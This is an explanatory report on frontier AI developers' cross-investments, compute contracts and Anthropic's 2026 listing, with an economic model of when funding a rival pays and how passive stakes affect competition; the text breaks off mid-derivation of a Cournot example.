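# Why AI Developers Fund or Refuse to Fund Their Rivals, and What Competition Does to Safety

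## Who builds frontier AI and who pays for it

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The best known in late 2026 include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. They sell to many of the same customers. Some companies that compete at this level also own shares in their rivals or rent them the computers their models run on. Google and Amazon both sell their own models, yet together they have put roughly $51 billion into Anthropic, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon has also promised $50 billion to OpenAI.

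Why would a company pay for a product that competes with its own, and when does it do better to refuse? The choice may also affect safety. Developers test their models for dangerous behaviour before release, but testing takes time, so a developer that fears losing to a rival has a reason to do less of it. A company that funds a rival speeds that rival up but also stands to gain from its success, so the investment could make developers more or less careful.

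### What it costs to stay at the frontier

Training a model means running enormous amounts of text, images and code through specialised chips, often for weeks or months, while software adjusts the billions of internal numbers that determine the model's answers. The chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity they use are together called compute. A developer's company-wide accounts are a better guide to the cost of staying at the frontier than the price of one training run, which leaves out experiments, failed runs and the chips that answer customers' requests once the model is on sale.

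Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025 and almost $9 billion in the first half of 2026, Mint reported from the company's prospectus (the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public). The 2025 spending was about 1.6 times that year's revenue, which was $4.59 billion according to Financial Express. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, revenue reached $16.96 billion, and the company had an operating loss (the loss from running the business, before financing items) of $567 million, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

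OpenAI, by contrast, spent about two dollars for each one it earned in the third quarter. Jin, in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, reported revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the quarter. In early November OpenAI raised $11 billion, the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). It had first hoped for at least $30 billion. Even the full $20 billion would cover less than six months of losses at the third-quarter rate.

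Anthropic's need for outside money is less obvious than OpenAI's, since it was close to breaking even and had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It needs the money because of its spending commitments, which the same Tech Portal article put at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that was due within twelve months. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion, so even before paying staff, it would not quite earn enough in a year at that rate to cover those payments.

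A developer signs such contracts because data centres take years to build and suppliers want a customer before they start. It has to guess how much compute it will need, and it bears the cost if it guesses wrong. Anthropic, for example, owes Google and Amazon minimum payments "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus Lichtenberg quoted. These commitments may look modest if revenue keeps growing as it did in 2026, but they will not shrink if growth slows. Outside money lets the developer pay its bills before the income arrives, and it reassures suppliers that the developer will still be in business.

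A developer can also get compute by leasing chips that another company buys with borrowed money. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone have been arranging about $36 billion of debt for a company that exists only to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Augment is an investment platform, and its reconstruction of the filing is weaker evidence than the filing itself.

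### The kinds of company involved

OpenAI and Anthropic develop AI models but have no cloud business. Their money comes from model revenue and investors, and they depend on other companies for most of their compute.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft are cloud providers, which rent out compute, and they also build models. They can pay for their own research with profits from advertising, retail or software. Many corporate customers buy Claude through an existing account with one of the three, and that provider keeps a fee. Lichtenberg found that Anthropic got 11% of its revenue this way in 2023 and about 44% between January and September 2026.

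Nvidia designs the chips that most developers train on, and it earns money whichever developer is ahead. AMD sells competing chips. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter analysis of the final prospectus, reports that Broadcom provides computing equipment that Anthropic rents and has offered to lend Anthropic part of the rent.

SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), trains its own model, Grok, and also rents compute to Anthropic, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of these descriptions. Mint put the rental contract at $120.5 billion through 2029, about as much as Anthropic has committed to Google over a longer period. Either side can cancel the contract on 90 days' notice.

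Labels like "supplier" and "customer" therefore describe a company's role in a particular relationship. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used software to extract relationships between about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. They treat the industry as a network because one firm can supply another in one deal and depend on it in the next. Where the links form a closed loop, they note, no organisation is clearly upstream (the provider) or downstream (the recipient).

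### The forms the money takes

Equity is ownership in a company. A share gives its holder a claim on part of the company's value and usually a vote. The company doesn't have to repay the money investors put in, so they gain if it prospers and can lose their whole investment if it fails.

Anthropic went public on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), the public sale came to about $93.5 billion at $83 a share, with about $91.6 billion going to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Seven technology companies bought a further $26 billion of shares privately at the same price: Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, the memory maker Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. OpenAI does not plan to list before 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*.

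The listing changed shareholders' stakes in Anthropic. Google held about 12.6% beforehand, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, and 13.4% afterwards, according to Lichtenberg. Amazon held 14.6% afterwards. Both final figures exclude the extra shares that the underwriting banks then bought, which slightly dilute the two holdings.

Amazon acquired its stake in Anthropic partly through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender may exchange for shares at a price agreed in advance. The lender can take the shares if the company does well and can still ask for repayment if it does badly. Amazon lent Anthropic money this way in 2023 and 2024, and its notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). A million dollars lent at the lower price converts into about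 478,000 shares, which are worth almost $40 million at $83 each. Amazon has converted only some of its notes. Converting them all would give it 23.6% of Anthropic, but the notes carry an ownership cap, which Amazon chose not to waive for the listing.

These notes also explain why Anthropic's reported loss makes its finances look much worse than they are. The company reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Of that, $94.3 billion came from revaluing its financing agreements, chiefly the convertible notes, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). As Anthropic's valuation rose, so did the value of the shares it owed to noteholders, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though it isn't cash spent running the business.

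A contingent tranche is a part of an announced investment that the investor pays only if stated conditions are met. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in steps, as the delivery and deployment of its chips reached certain milestones. In November it paid $2.5 billion at once, and Zinner explains that this counts against the earlier promise, so at most $2.5 billion remains. Google's $10 billion purchase likewise used up half of the $20 billion it still had on offer. Of the $26 billion private sale, $12.5 billion was therefore money Anthropic could already have drawn on later if it met the conditions, and only $13.5 billion was new. Announcements in this industry tend to lead with the largest possible total. Google's April deal with Anthropic was headlined at $40 billion, but the text of Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* shows that the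 firm commitment was $10 billion.

A passive stake is a share in a company's value that gives no say in its decisions. Amazon's and Google's entire stakes in Anthropic are passive, as are the shares from the private sale. This stock, which Anthropic calls Class N, carries the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no vote on general matters. A passive shareholder may still have influence in other ways. If it is also a supplier, its contract can set when financing becomes available or what happens if the rent is late. Zinner points out that having such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

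### Who funds, supplies and competes with whom

The main pairs as of late November 2026 are listed below. The Amazon and Google stakes and the minimum payments come from Lichtenberg, who took them from Anthropic's final prospectus. The AMD and Broadcom terms come from Zinner, and the sums promised to OpenAI come from Nairametrics. This list and the dataset of Cen and colleagues both rely on public documents, so they leave out private deals.

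| Pair | Investment | Supply | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | Amazon owns 14.6%, without votes, plus unconverted notes | Amazon rents out compute (at least $110bn to 2036) and resells Claude | Amazon's Nova models against Claude |
| Google and Anthropic | Google owns 13.4%, without votes; up to $10bn more on conditions | Google rents out compute (at least $121.3bn to 2033) and resells Claude | Gemini against Claude |
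| Microsoft and Anthropic | Microsoft bought non-voting shares in November 2026 | Microsoft sells computing capacity and resells Claude | Microsoft's own models and assistants against Claude |
| Nvidia and Anthropic | Nvidia bought $10bn of non-voting shares | Nvidia's chips, directly or through partners | Slight |
| AMD and Anthropic | AMD bought $2.5bn of non-voting shares; up to $2.5bn more on conditions | AMD's chips | None to speak of |
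| Broadcom and Anthropic | Broadcom bought about $1bn of non-voting shares | Computing equipment, and financing for the rent | None to speak of |
| SpaceXAI and Anthropic | None disclosed | SpaceXAI rents out compute ($120.5bn through 2029, cancellable) | Grok against Claude |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Microsoft has been a shareholder since 2019 | Microsoft rents out compute | Microsoft's own models and assistants against ChatGPT |
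| Amazon and OpenAI | Amazon promised $50bn in February 2026 | Amazon rents out compute | Nova against OpenAI's models |
| Nvidia and OpenAI | Nvidia promised $30bn in February 2026 | Nvidia's chips | Slight |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | None | None | Direct, above all for business customers |

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that none of them has picked a winner. OpenAI's last big round had raised $122 billion by March 2026. Amazon and Nvidia had promised OpenAI $80 billion in February, and this appears to be part of the same round, because OpenAI was valued at $730 billion before the February investment and $852 billion after the round. If so, these two suppliers provided about two thirds of the money. Much of an investment like this can return to the investor as payment for chips or compute, an arrangement known as circular financing.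 In April, for instance, Amazon announced a $5 billion investment in Anthropic, with up to $20 billion to follow, and Anthropic agreed to spend $100 billion on Amazon's compute.

The entries under "Rivalry" cover ordinary competition, which is not yet a race. In a race, arriving before rivals earns a reward, so each firm gains by speeding up. Two bakeries on one street compete without racing, because the one that opened a month later can still sell bread. AI developers often talk as if they were in a race. Axios reported that OpenAI wrote to its shareholders in early April 2026 that it had far more compute than Anthropic and expected to reach 30 gigawatts by 2030. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. How big the reward for arriving first is, and whether it lasts, is open to dispute, and much of the argument about safety depends on it.

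Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". The arrangement looks even odder from Google's side, because Google sells Gemini to many of the companies that Anthropic wants as customers. Google's investment can pay for the compute that trains the next Claude, and if that model is better than Gemini, some of those companies will switch. Google is then paid for the compute, perhaps receives a fee on the sale, and has a claim to 13.4% of whatever Anthropic earns, but it might otherwise have kept the customer's whole payment.

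## When funding a rival pays: the investor's calculation

Google's decision about Anthropic, like any company's decision to pay for a competing model, comes down to one comparison. On one side are the stake, the compute sales and whatever else the deal brings. On the other is the business that the investor loses because its money made a rival stronger. Funding the rival pays when

sV − I + mC + O > qL

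The investor pays I and receives a share s of a rival worth V, so sV − I is the profit or loss on the stake itself. C is the extra compute the rival buys from the investor because of the deal, and m is the fraction of those sales left after costs. O is the value of everything else, such as contract rights, an option to invest more later, or early information about the rival's technology. L is the profit the investor's own model business would lose if the rival grew stronger, and q is the probability that the rival could not have raised the money elsewhere.

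Funding is decisive if no one else would have supplied the money and the recipient could not have done the same work without it. If the investor is sure that its money is decisive, q is 1 and all of L counts against the deal. If another investor would provide the same sum, q is 0. The rival then grows stronger whatever this investor does, so the lost business doesn't count against the deal.

### Filling in the terms

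A fairly priced stake is worth what it costs, so sV equals I and the shares add nothing to the calculation. Real prices can be too high or too low. *Financial Contracting with Strategic Investors* (2007), a study of companies that invest in start-ups, found that start-ups got higher valuations from corporate investors that competed with them. The study links the premium to moral hazard, the danger that one side will act against the other once the deal is signed. This evidence suggests that a competitor should expect to overpay a little.

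Google seems to have had the opposite experience in April 2026. It invested $10 billion in Anthropic at a valuation of $350 billion, although Anthropic had turned down venture capital offers at $800 billion or more, according to The Next Web's *Google is investing up to $40 billion in a company*. At the lower valuation, $10 billion buys about 2.9% of Anthropic, a share that would be worth about $23 billion at the higher one. The gap is large, although a declined offer is weaker evidence of value than a completed sale. Anthropic preferred partners that could bring compute as well as cash, so it probably accepted part of the discount in exchange for access to chips.

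The recipient has to want the deal too. *A theory of strategic venture investing* (Hellmann, 2002) models a start-up choosing between a corporate investor and an independent one. If the start-up's product complements the corporation's, the start-up does best with the corporation's money. If the products are mild substitutes, it prefers an independent investor, and if they are strong substitutes, the best arrangement in the model is a syndicate (a group of investors who share the deal). Google's investment in Anthropic is hard to classify because Anthropic's demand for compute complements Google's cloud business, while Claude competes with Gemini.

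The compute term counts only extra spending, meaning purchases the rival would not have made without the investment. When Amazon invested in Anthropic in April 2026, Anthropic promised to spend $100 billion or more on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to the technology news site GeekWire. Anthropic was already using more than a million of Amazon's chips and would surely have bought some of that compute anyway. At a margin of 30%, a $100 billion commitment is worth $30 billion to Amazon if all of it is extra and $6 billion if only a fifth is, before discounting for the ten-year wait.

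Jason Zander, who ran Microsoft's cloud business Azure, applied the same test in 2017, when OpenAI asked for compute worth about $300 million at list prices. He wrote that the deal would need to bring in at least $500 million of additional revenue that Microsoft couldn't get more efficiently another way, according to Windows Central. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft, according to emails in Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026).

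L depends on how much the investor earns, or hopes to earn, from its own models. It is close to zero for a chip designer such as Nvidia and much larger for Google.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, an investor buys a fairly priced stake, so sV − I is zero. The contract gives it nothing else of value, so O is also zero. The rival buys an extra $40 billion of compute from the investor at a margin of 0.3, which earns the investor $12 billion. If the rival grows stronger, the investor loses $30 billion of profit from its own models. Investing therefore pays if 30q is less than 12, which means q must be below 0.4.

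An investor that puts q at 0.1 expects to lose 3 of model profit and comes out 9 ahead. One that puts it at 0.7 expects to lose 21 and comes out 9 behind. The break-even point moves a long way when the other numbers change:

| Case | Compute profit (mC) | Loss if the rival grows (L) | Investing pays if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 12 | 30 | 0.40 |
| Margin falls to 0.2 | 8 | 30 | 0.27 |
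| Margin rises to 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 0.67 |
| Twice as much model profit at risk | 12 | 60 | 0.20 |
| Half as much model profit at risk | 12 | 15 | 0.80 |
| Very little model profit at risk | 12 | 10 | Any value |

In the last case, the investor should fund the rival even if its money is certain to be decisive, because it earns more as a supplier than it loses as a competitor. A cloud provider with a weak model business might be in this position. A company that expects most of its future profit to come from its own models is nearer to the fourth row, where a one-in-five chance that its money is decisive is enough to make it indifferent between funding and refusing.

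### Refusing when others will pay

A developer that refuses to fund a rival gives up the investment gains without protecting itself if other investors are eager to put in the money. But if the rival can't raise the money elsewhere, a developer with a valuable model business of its own has good reason to hesitate.

Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI in 2017 come close to a test of the first half. OpenAI wanted compute to train a system that could beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2. Microsoft refused, and OpenAI signed a contract with Google for the project, according to GeekWire's history of the relationship. That history draws on more than 200 court documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which GeekWire warns are a partial record that supports his claims. Still, the sequence is clear enough to show that Microsoft's refusal did not stop the work, so its q for that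 project was close to zero.

Microsoft may not have made a mistake, because a low q removes only one reason to refuse. The left-hand side must also be positive for the investment to pay, and Zander thought the deal would lose far too much money. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, pointed out that if Microsoft refused, OpenAI might go to Amazon and disparage Azure, but he doubted that avoiding this was worth what OpenAI was asking. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would leave for Amazon and then produce a major innovation that Microsoft's competitors could share.

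If every funder reasons this way, together they can finance a competitor that none of them wanted. Suppose a rival needs at least $50 billion and six companies could each invest $10 billion. Any five are enough, so each company can reason that its own refusal would change nothing. As in the starting example, each company gains 12 from investing and loses 30 if the rival gets its money. If the other five invest, a company therefore loses 30 by staying out but only 18 overall by joining them. All six invest, and each ends up worse off than if none had.

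This result requires at least one more investor than the round needs. If only five companies were available to raise the same $50 billion, each one that expected the other four to pay would see that the round depended on it. It would then refuse, giving up a gain of 12 to avoid a loss of 30, and the round would fail. In both versions, the companies leave harm to anyone outside the group, such as a greater risk of catastrophe, out of their calculations.

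Similar reasoning appears in real deals. The Next Web argues that if Google hadn't invested in Anthropic, Amazon or another company would have become its main supplier, much like what Zander had feared about OpenAI about eight years earlier. But the six companies in the example are all rivals of the firm they fund, while real funding rounds also include investors with no model business to protect. Those investors would put in money even if they knew their refusal would stop the developer. A promising developer might therefore keep going even if every cloud provider refused to fund it, at least if it could find the chips. There is also little evidence that Google or Amazon would prefer that Anthropic didn't exist, given how much compute it buys.

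### The investor's own laboratory or the rival's

A company that wants a share of a new technology can also build it. Economists have studied a version of this choice since the 1960s by asking whether an established firm or a newcomer has more reason to pay for an invention.

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) compared two settings for an invention that makes a product cheaper to produce. In the first, a monopolist is safe from entry and is the only firm that can invent. It gains its profit after the invention minus its profit before. In the second, an inventor charges royalties to a competitive industry and has no earlier profit to subtract. If the cost saving is large enough, the inventor collects everything that a monopolist with the new method would earn, so the monopolist's incentive is smaller by exactly its earlier profit. For smaller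 inventions, the monopolist still gains less because it sells fewer units than a competitive industry would, so the saving applies to fewer units. The economist Jean Tirole later named this the replacement effect because the established firm is partly replacing its own profits.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery (1982) dropped the assumption that the monopolist is safe by letting a newcomer compete for the patent, which goes to whoever spends most. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of the field, Gilbert (2006) explains why the monopolist may spend more than the newcomer. The monopolist keeps its monopoly if it wins but has to share the market if it loses. Competition would reduce the two firms' combined profit, so the monopolist would lose more from sharing the market than the newcomer would gain. Both would bid the same if the invention were so good that the old technology no longer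 limited what the winner could charge.

Both results follow from one set of invented numbers. Suppose an established firm earns 10 today and would earn 12 if it alone had the new technology. If a newcomer got the technology instead, the newcomer would earn 5 and the established firm would earn 4.

- In Arrow's setting nobody else can enter, so the established firm compares 12 with 10 and will spend at most 2. A newcomer with no existing profit would spend up to 5.
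- In Gilbert and Newbery's setting the newcomer will get the technology unless the established firm does. The firm compares 12 with 4 and will spend up to 8, which is more than the newcomer can afford.

Arrow did not write about funding rivals, but his setting corresponds to a q of 1, since nothing happens unless the established firm pays. The firm would put little into its own laboratory and should put nothing into a newcomer's. If it funded the newcomer, its profit would fall from 10 to 4, and a 14% share of the newcomer's earnings would return only 0.7. Gilbert and Newbery's result also favours the firm's own laboratory, but it implies spending heavily there to arrive first and keep the newcomer out. Funding the newcomer in return for a minority stake would instead help it enter the market.

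Google spends heavily on Gemini, as Gilbert and Newbery would predict, but it also funds Anthropic, perhaps because frontier AI meets few of their conditions. The conditions Gilbert lists include that the highest spender almost certainly wins the patent, the patent keeps everyone else out, there is no other way into the market, and the established firm starts with no competitors. Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) note that this kind of pre-emption can produce patents that the owner neither uses nor licenses. No developer can similarly prevent others from building frontier models. If Google cannot keep Anthropic out, it faces the lower profit whether it invests or not, and q is again close to zero. A stake and a compute contract then recover part of the profit it would lose anyway.

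Uncertainty weakens the case for pre-emption further. Reinganum's reply to Gilbert and Newbery, *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1984), assumes that spending raises the chance of success without guaranteeing it, and finds that the established firm invests less than the challenger. Gilbert adds that this can reverse if the old product is a close substitute for the new one. Evidence from makers of hard disk drives between 1981 and 1998 favours the replacement effect. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, found that established firms had strong reasons to pre-empt and a substantial cost advantage, yet their reluctance to reduce sales of their older products explained at least 57% of the gap in innovation between them and newcomers. Disk drives are too different from language models for the percentage to carry over, but the study shows that the effect can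 be large in practice.

A company might also let the better laboratory do the work and buy the result. Salant's (1982) *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* showed that if firms can sell patents after the race, the more efficient researcher always wins and nobody patents just to block a rival. Microsoft came close to this arrangement in 2019, when it invested $1 billion in OpenAI and received a commercial licence to its technology and exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing.

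Scott had argued for the deal in *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), an email to Nadella and Bill Gates that later became a court exhibit. Microsoft had taken about six months to reproduce BERT-large, a language model that Google had built at least six months before that. Scott judged that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella replied that the email explained why he wanted the investment. He later testified that Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI.

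The inequality helps explain how Nadella and Scott could disagree with Gates while both sides were being reasonable. Microsoft had few advanced models for OpenAI to displace, so L was small. It may even have been negative, because Scott was worried about Google, and a stronger OpenAI could take business from it. O was large because of the licence. For the compute term, Amy Hood, the finance chief, expected Azure revenue to far exceed Microsoft's return on the investment itself, which OpenAI had capped. Gates's plan would have given Microsoft full ownership of whatever it built, but only after it had caught up.

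How far behind a company is should affect the choice, though theory doesn't settle how. In some of the patent races that Gilbert surveys, a firm that falls far enough behind may as well give up, because the leader can always stay ahead. In others, the follower spends more than the leader to catch up. Google did the latter with coding in 2026, when it assembled a "strike team" to close the gap between Gemini and Claude, according to The Next Web. At the time, it was also investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude.

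### Where the calculation can go wrong

V and L both rise when the rival does well, so a stake partly insures the investor against the rival's success. Suppose the investor pays $14 billion for 14% of a rival that will turn out to be worth either $200 billion or nothing, with equal chances. The investor's profit from its own models would fall by $60 billion if the rival succeeds and stay the same if it fails. Other investors will fund the rival in any case. The stake would gain $14 billion if the rival succeeds and lose $14 billion if it fails, so the investor would lose $46 billion or $14 billion overall, instead of $60 billion or nothing. The average loss is $30 billion either way, but the stake narrows the range.

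The stake provides little insurance, though. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, so if a dollar of profit moves from Gemini to Claude, Google gets back about 13 cents through its shares. Anthropic would have to gain about $7.50 for every dollar Google lost to cover the loss, which is possible only if most of Anthropic's growth comes from new customers or from other companies' customers. An investor that paid a fair price has already paid for the expected growth, so its shares compensate it only for success beyond that. Owning part of a rival may also change how hard the investor competes on price, which would alter L again. At the least, a company that justifies its investment with an optimistic V should use the same forecast to estimate L.

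The probability q is harder to estimate because it depends on what other investors would have done after a refusal that never happened. Rejected offers are useful evidence, and the offers Anthropic received from venture investors suggest that Google's cash was not decisive in April 2026. But Google also promised five gigawatts of computing capacity, which a venture fund could not have matched, and Anthropic had acknowledged that month that demand was straining its systems. So q can be low for a deal's money and higher for its computing capacity.

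The value of q also changes from one round to the next. OpenAI's round in the autumn of 2026 fell short of its first target, which suggests that each investor still willing to pay had become more important. Replacement money may also arrive late. If a refusal would only delay the rival by six months, it would save the investor six months of lost business, not all of L.

The investor has to make these judgements with poor information, and the company asking for money has an incentive to make its alternatives look good. In January 2018, one sign Microsoft's executives had that OpenAI might turn to Amazon was that OpenAI's people had recently been visiting the area around Amazon's Seattle headquarters. Executives who already want a deal can easily persuade themselves that another investor would have funded the company.

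Executives may favor or oppose a deal for reasons other than profit. Arrow observed that managers who share a company's risks with its stockholders no longer receive the full reward of their decisions, and that other motives, including prestige, can take its place. When Microsoft first courted OpenAI in 2016, its internal slides mentioned "thought leadership" and a "halo effect" for Azure. A good reputation helps sell cloud services, so these benefits may belong in the calculation, but they are hard to price and also please the executives who sign the deal. An executive who wants to be associated with the most admired AI laboratory may overpay for a stake in it.

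The desire for control can discourage a company from funding a rival. A company can direct its own laboratory, but it may have little say over one it funds. Scott complained to his colleagues that OpenAI in 2018 was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". An executive who finds that intolerable may turn down a profitable stake and build in-house at greater cost.

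## Owning shares in a competitor

Google owns a passive stake in Anthropic and has no seat on its board. The stake offsets part of Google's loss when a customer leaves Gemini for Claude, so in theory Google has slightly less reason to compete for that customer.

### How Google built its stake

Google first invested in Anthropic in 2023, paying about $300 million when the company was worth around $5 billion, according to The Next Web. By October 2025 it had invested roughly $3 billion, with $2 billion in 2023 and $1 billion in 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. These early purchases account for most of Google's stake, which The Next Web put at about 14% in April 2026. A contract capped the stake at 15%.

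The plan of April 2026 was far larger: $10 billion at once, up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met performance targets, and five gigawatts of compute over five years. Neither company disclosed the targets, but Google seems to have paid part of the conditional $30 billion within weeks. Alphabet (2026), Google's parent company, reported that at the end of June it still owed an unnamed private company up to $20 billion, depending on milestones that run to 2030. That is the amount that would remain if Google had paid Anthropic $10 billion of the conditional money. The total Alphabet had spent on its private holdings also rose by about $19 billion in the first half of the year, close to the $20 billion that this payment and the initial investment would total.

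According to NDTV Profit, Google made its November purchase under a separate March agreement that let it buy up to $10 billion of shares at the price the public paid.

| Date | Google paid | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $2bn | Anthropic worth about $5bn at the first purchase |
| 2025 | About $1bn | Not disclosed |
| April 2026 | $10bn | Anthropic valued at $350bn |
| By the end of June 2026 | $10bn (inferred from Alphabet's accounts) | Not disclosed |
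| November 2026 | $10bn | $83 a share |

Google has paid about $33 billion for its Anthropic shares, nine tenths of it in 2026, but its percentage has hardly changed. The $10 billion it spent in November bought less than 1% of the company, while the same amount bought almost 3% in April. Anthropic was also selling new shares to other investors, including a $65 billion round in the second quarter, which made existing holdings a smaller fraction of the company. Much of Google's recent money has gone toward keeping its percentage from falling.

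Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and a November amendment put Google's stake after the listing at 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Google's final stake was 13.4%, as Lichtenberg reported, because Anthropic raised the number of new shares on sale from about 801 million to 956 million.

Even 13.4% may overstate Google's long-run share of the profits, because it is based only on existing shares, and employees and noteholders can claim more. At the end of the first day's trading, Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion on its existing shares and $1.8 trillion with those claims included, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Google owns roughly 1.77 billion shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record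 $107.3B IPO*. At the closing price of $97.17, they were worth about $172 billion, a little under 10% of the $1.8 trillion total.

### The gains in Alphabet's accounts

Anthropic's shares had no market price before November, so Alphabet valued them at what it had paid and adjusted the figure whenever Anthropic sold similar shares at a different price. Its profits jumped in the quarters when other investors bought in at higher valuations:

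| Quarter | Alphabet's gain or loss on all its shareholdings | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $10.7bn gain | Partly Anthropic, newly valued at $183bn |
| January to March 2026 | $36.9bn gain | Higher valuations of private holdings |
| April to June 2026 | $99.0bn gain | Anthropic and SpaceX |
| July to September 2026 | $8.7bn loss | Mostly SpaceX, it seems |

Alphabet doesn't publish a separate figure for Anthropic. Bank of America estimated that the rise in Anthropic's valuation from $380 billion to $965 billion produced about $80 billion of Alphabet's second-quarter gain, according to Financial Express' *Google earnings fine print*. That estimate is slightly too high, because Alphabet reported a gain of $77.4 billion on all its private holdings. Still, most of that gain must have come from Anthropic, which made up the bulk of those holdings.

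News reports disagree about what caused the third-quarter loss. TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* attributed it to SpaceX, while ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026), citing CNBC, attributed it to both SpaceX and Anthropic. SpaceX is the more likely cause. Its shares had been trading since June and had fallen sharply, whereas Alphabet would have written down its Anthropic stake only if shares had sold at a lower price or there was clear evidence that the business had been damaged.

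None of these gains brought Alphabet any cash. In the second quarter, investment gains made up $6.26 of its $9.11 in earnings per share, according to Fortune (2026). In the same quarter, Alphabet spent more than its operations brought in for the first time since it went public, by $5.86 billion.

A critic quoted by Fortune worried that investors like Google and Amazon can influence the value of an asset on their own books by doing business with the company that issued it. For instance, if Google's purchase sets a higher share price, Google can report a profit on the shares it already had. This concern is weaker for the second quarter of 2026, when venture funds such as Altimeter and Dragoneer also bought at the new valuation, and it should fade now that Anthropic's shares trade every day. Each one-dollar change in the share price changes the value of Google's stake by about $1.8 billion.

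A passive stake also spares Alphabet from reporting a share of Anthropic's losses, because Alphabet reports such shares only for companies over which it has significant influence. Microsoft, which held about 27% of OpenAI in the autumn of 2025, had to subtract $3.1 billion from its quarterly net income for OpenAI's losses, according to NDTV Profit.

### How much the stake protects Google

As insurance against losing customers to Claude, the stake may return even less than 13 cents for each dollar of lost profit. Suppose a company moves a $100 million contract from Gemini to Claude, and either developer would make $40 million in profit on it. Google's stake would return $5.4 million of the $40 million it loses, or only $3.8 million on the larger share count.

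Anthropic might also earn less from the contract than Google did. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out some costs, was 11% in the third quarter, according to the newsletter thezvi. At that margin, Google's share of the profit would be about $1.5 million.

The hedge looks better when measured by stock market value, because investors pay more for a dollar of Anthropic's revenue than of Google's. On its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about 19 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, while Alphabet was worth about 7 times. If a dollar of annual revenue moved from Alphabet to Anthropic and both ratios held, Alphabet's own business would lose about $7 of value and its stake in Anthropic would gain about $2.60, more than a third of the loss. However, these ratios are averages, and investors might treat a customer lost to Claude as a sign that Gemini will lose more. Google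 would also have to sell shares to turn the gain into cash.

Google's larger worry may be search, which brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. Based on its stake, Google's share of Anthropic's revenue that quarter would be about $2.3 billion before costs. Google would lose more than that if people's use of chatbots reduced its search revenue by 4%.

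The stake also protects Google against only one risk, that Claude beats Gemini. If OpenAI beats both, Google loses on its models and on its shares. If businesses cut back on AI in general, Gemini's sales and the value of the stake would both fall, and Anthropic might struggle to pay for the compute it has promised to buy from Google.

### Why a shareholder may compete less hard

Economists have known since the 1980s that a passive stake in a rival can weaken competition, even though it gives the investor no say over the rival. *The Competitive Effects of Partial Equity Interests and Joint Ventures* (Reynolds and Snapp, 1986) showed that when firms choose how much to produce, even small holdings in one another reduce total output. An investor that takes a sale from its rival loses its share of the profit the rival would have made, so the sale is worth a little less to it.

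*Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (O'Brien and Salop, 2000) distinguishes the right to a share of a company's profits from the power to make its decisions. If an investor in a rival has only a right to profits, the investor's own incentives change but the rival's don't. An investor that also has control could make the rival compete less aggressively. That can hurt customers more than a full merger would, because an investor with a small share of the profits bears little of the profit the rival loses. Google has no votes, so it doesn't have this control, at least formally.

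A Cournot duopoly shows the size of the effect. In this textbook market two firms each decide how much to produce, and the price falls as their combined output rises. Let the investor produce x and the rival y, let the price be 1 − x − y, and suppose that production costs nothing. The investor owns a share a of the rival, so it wants to maximise

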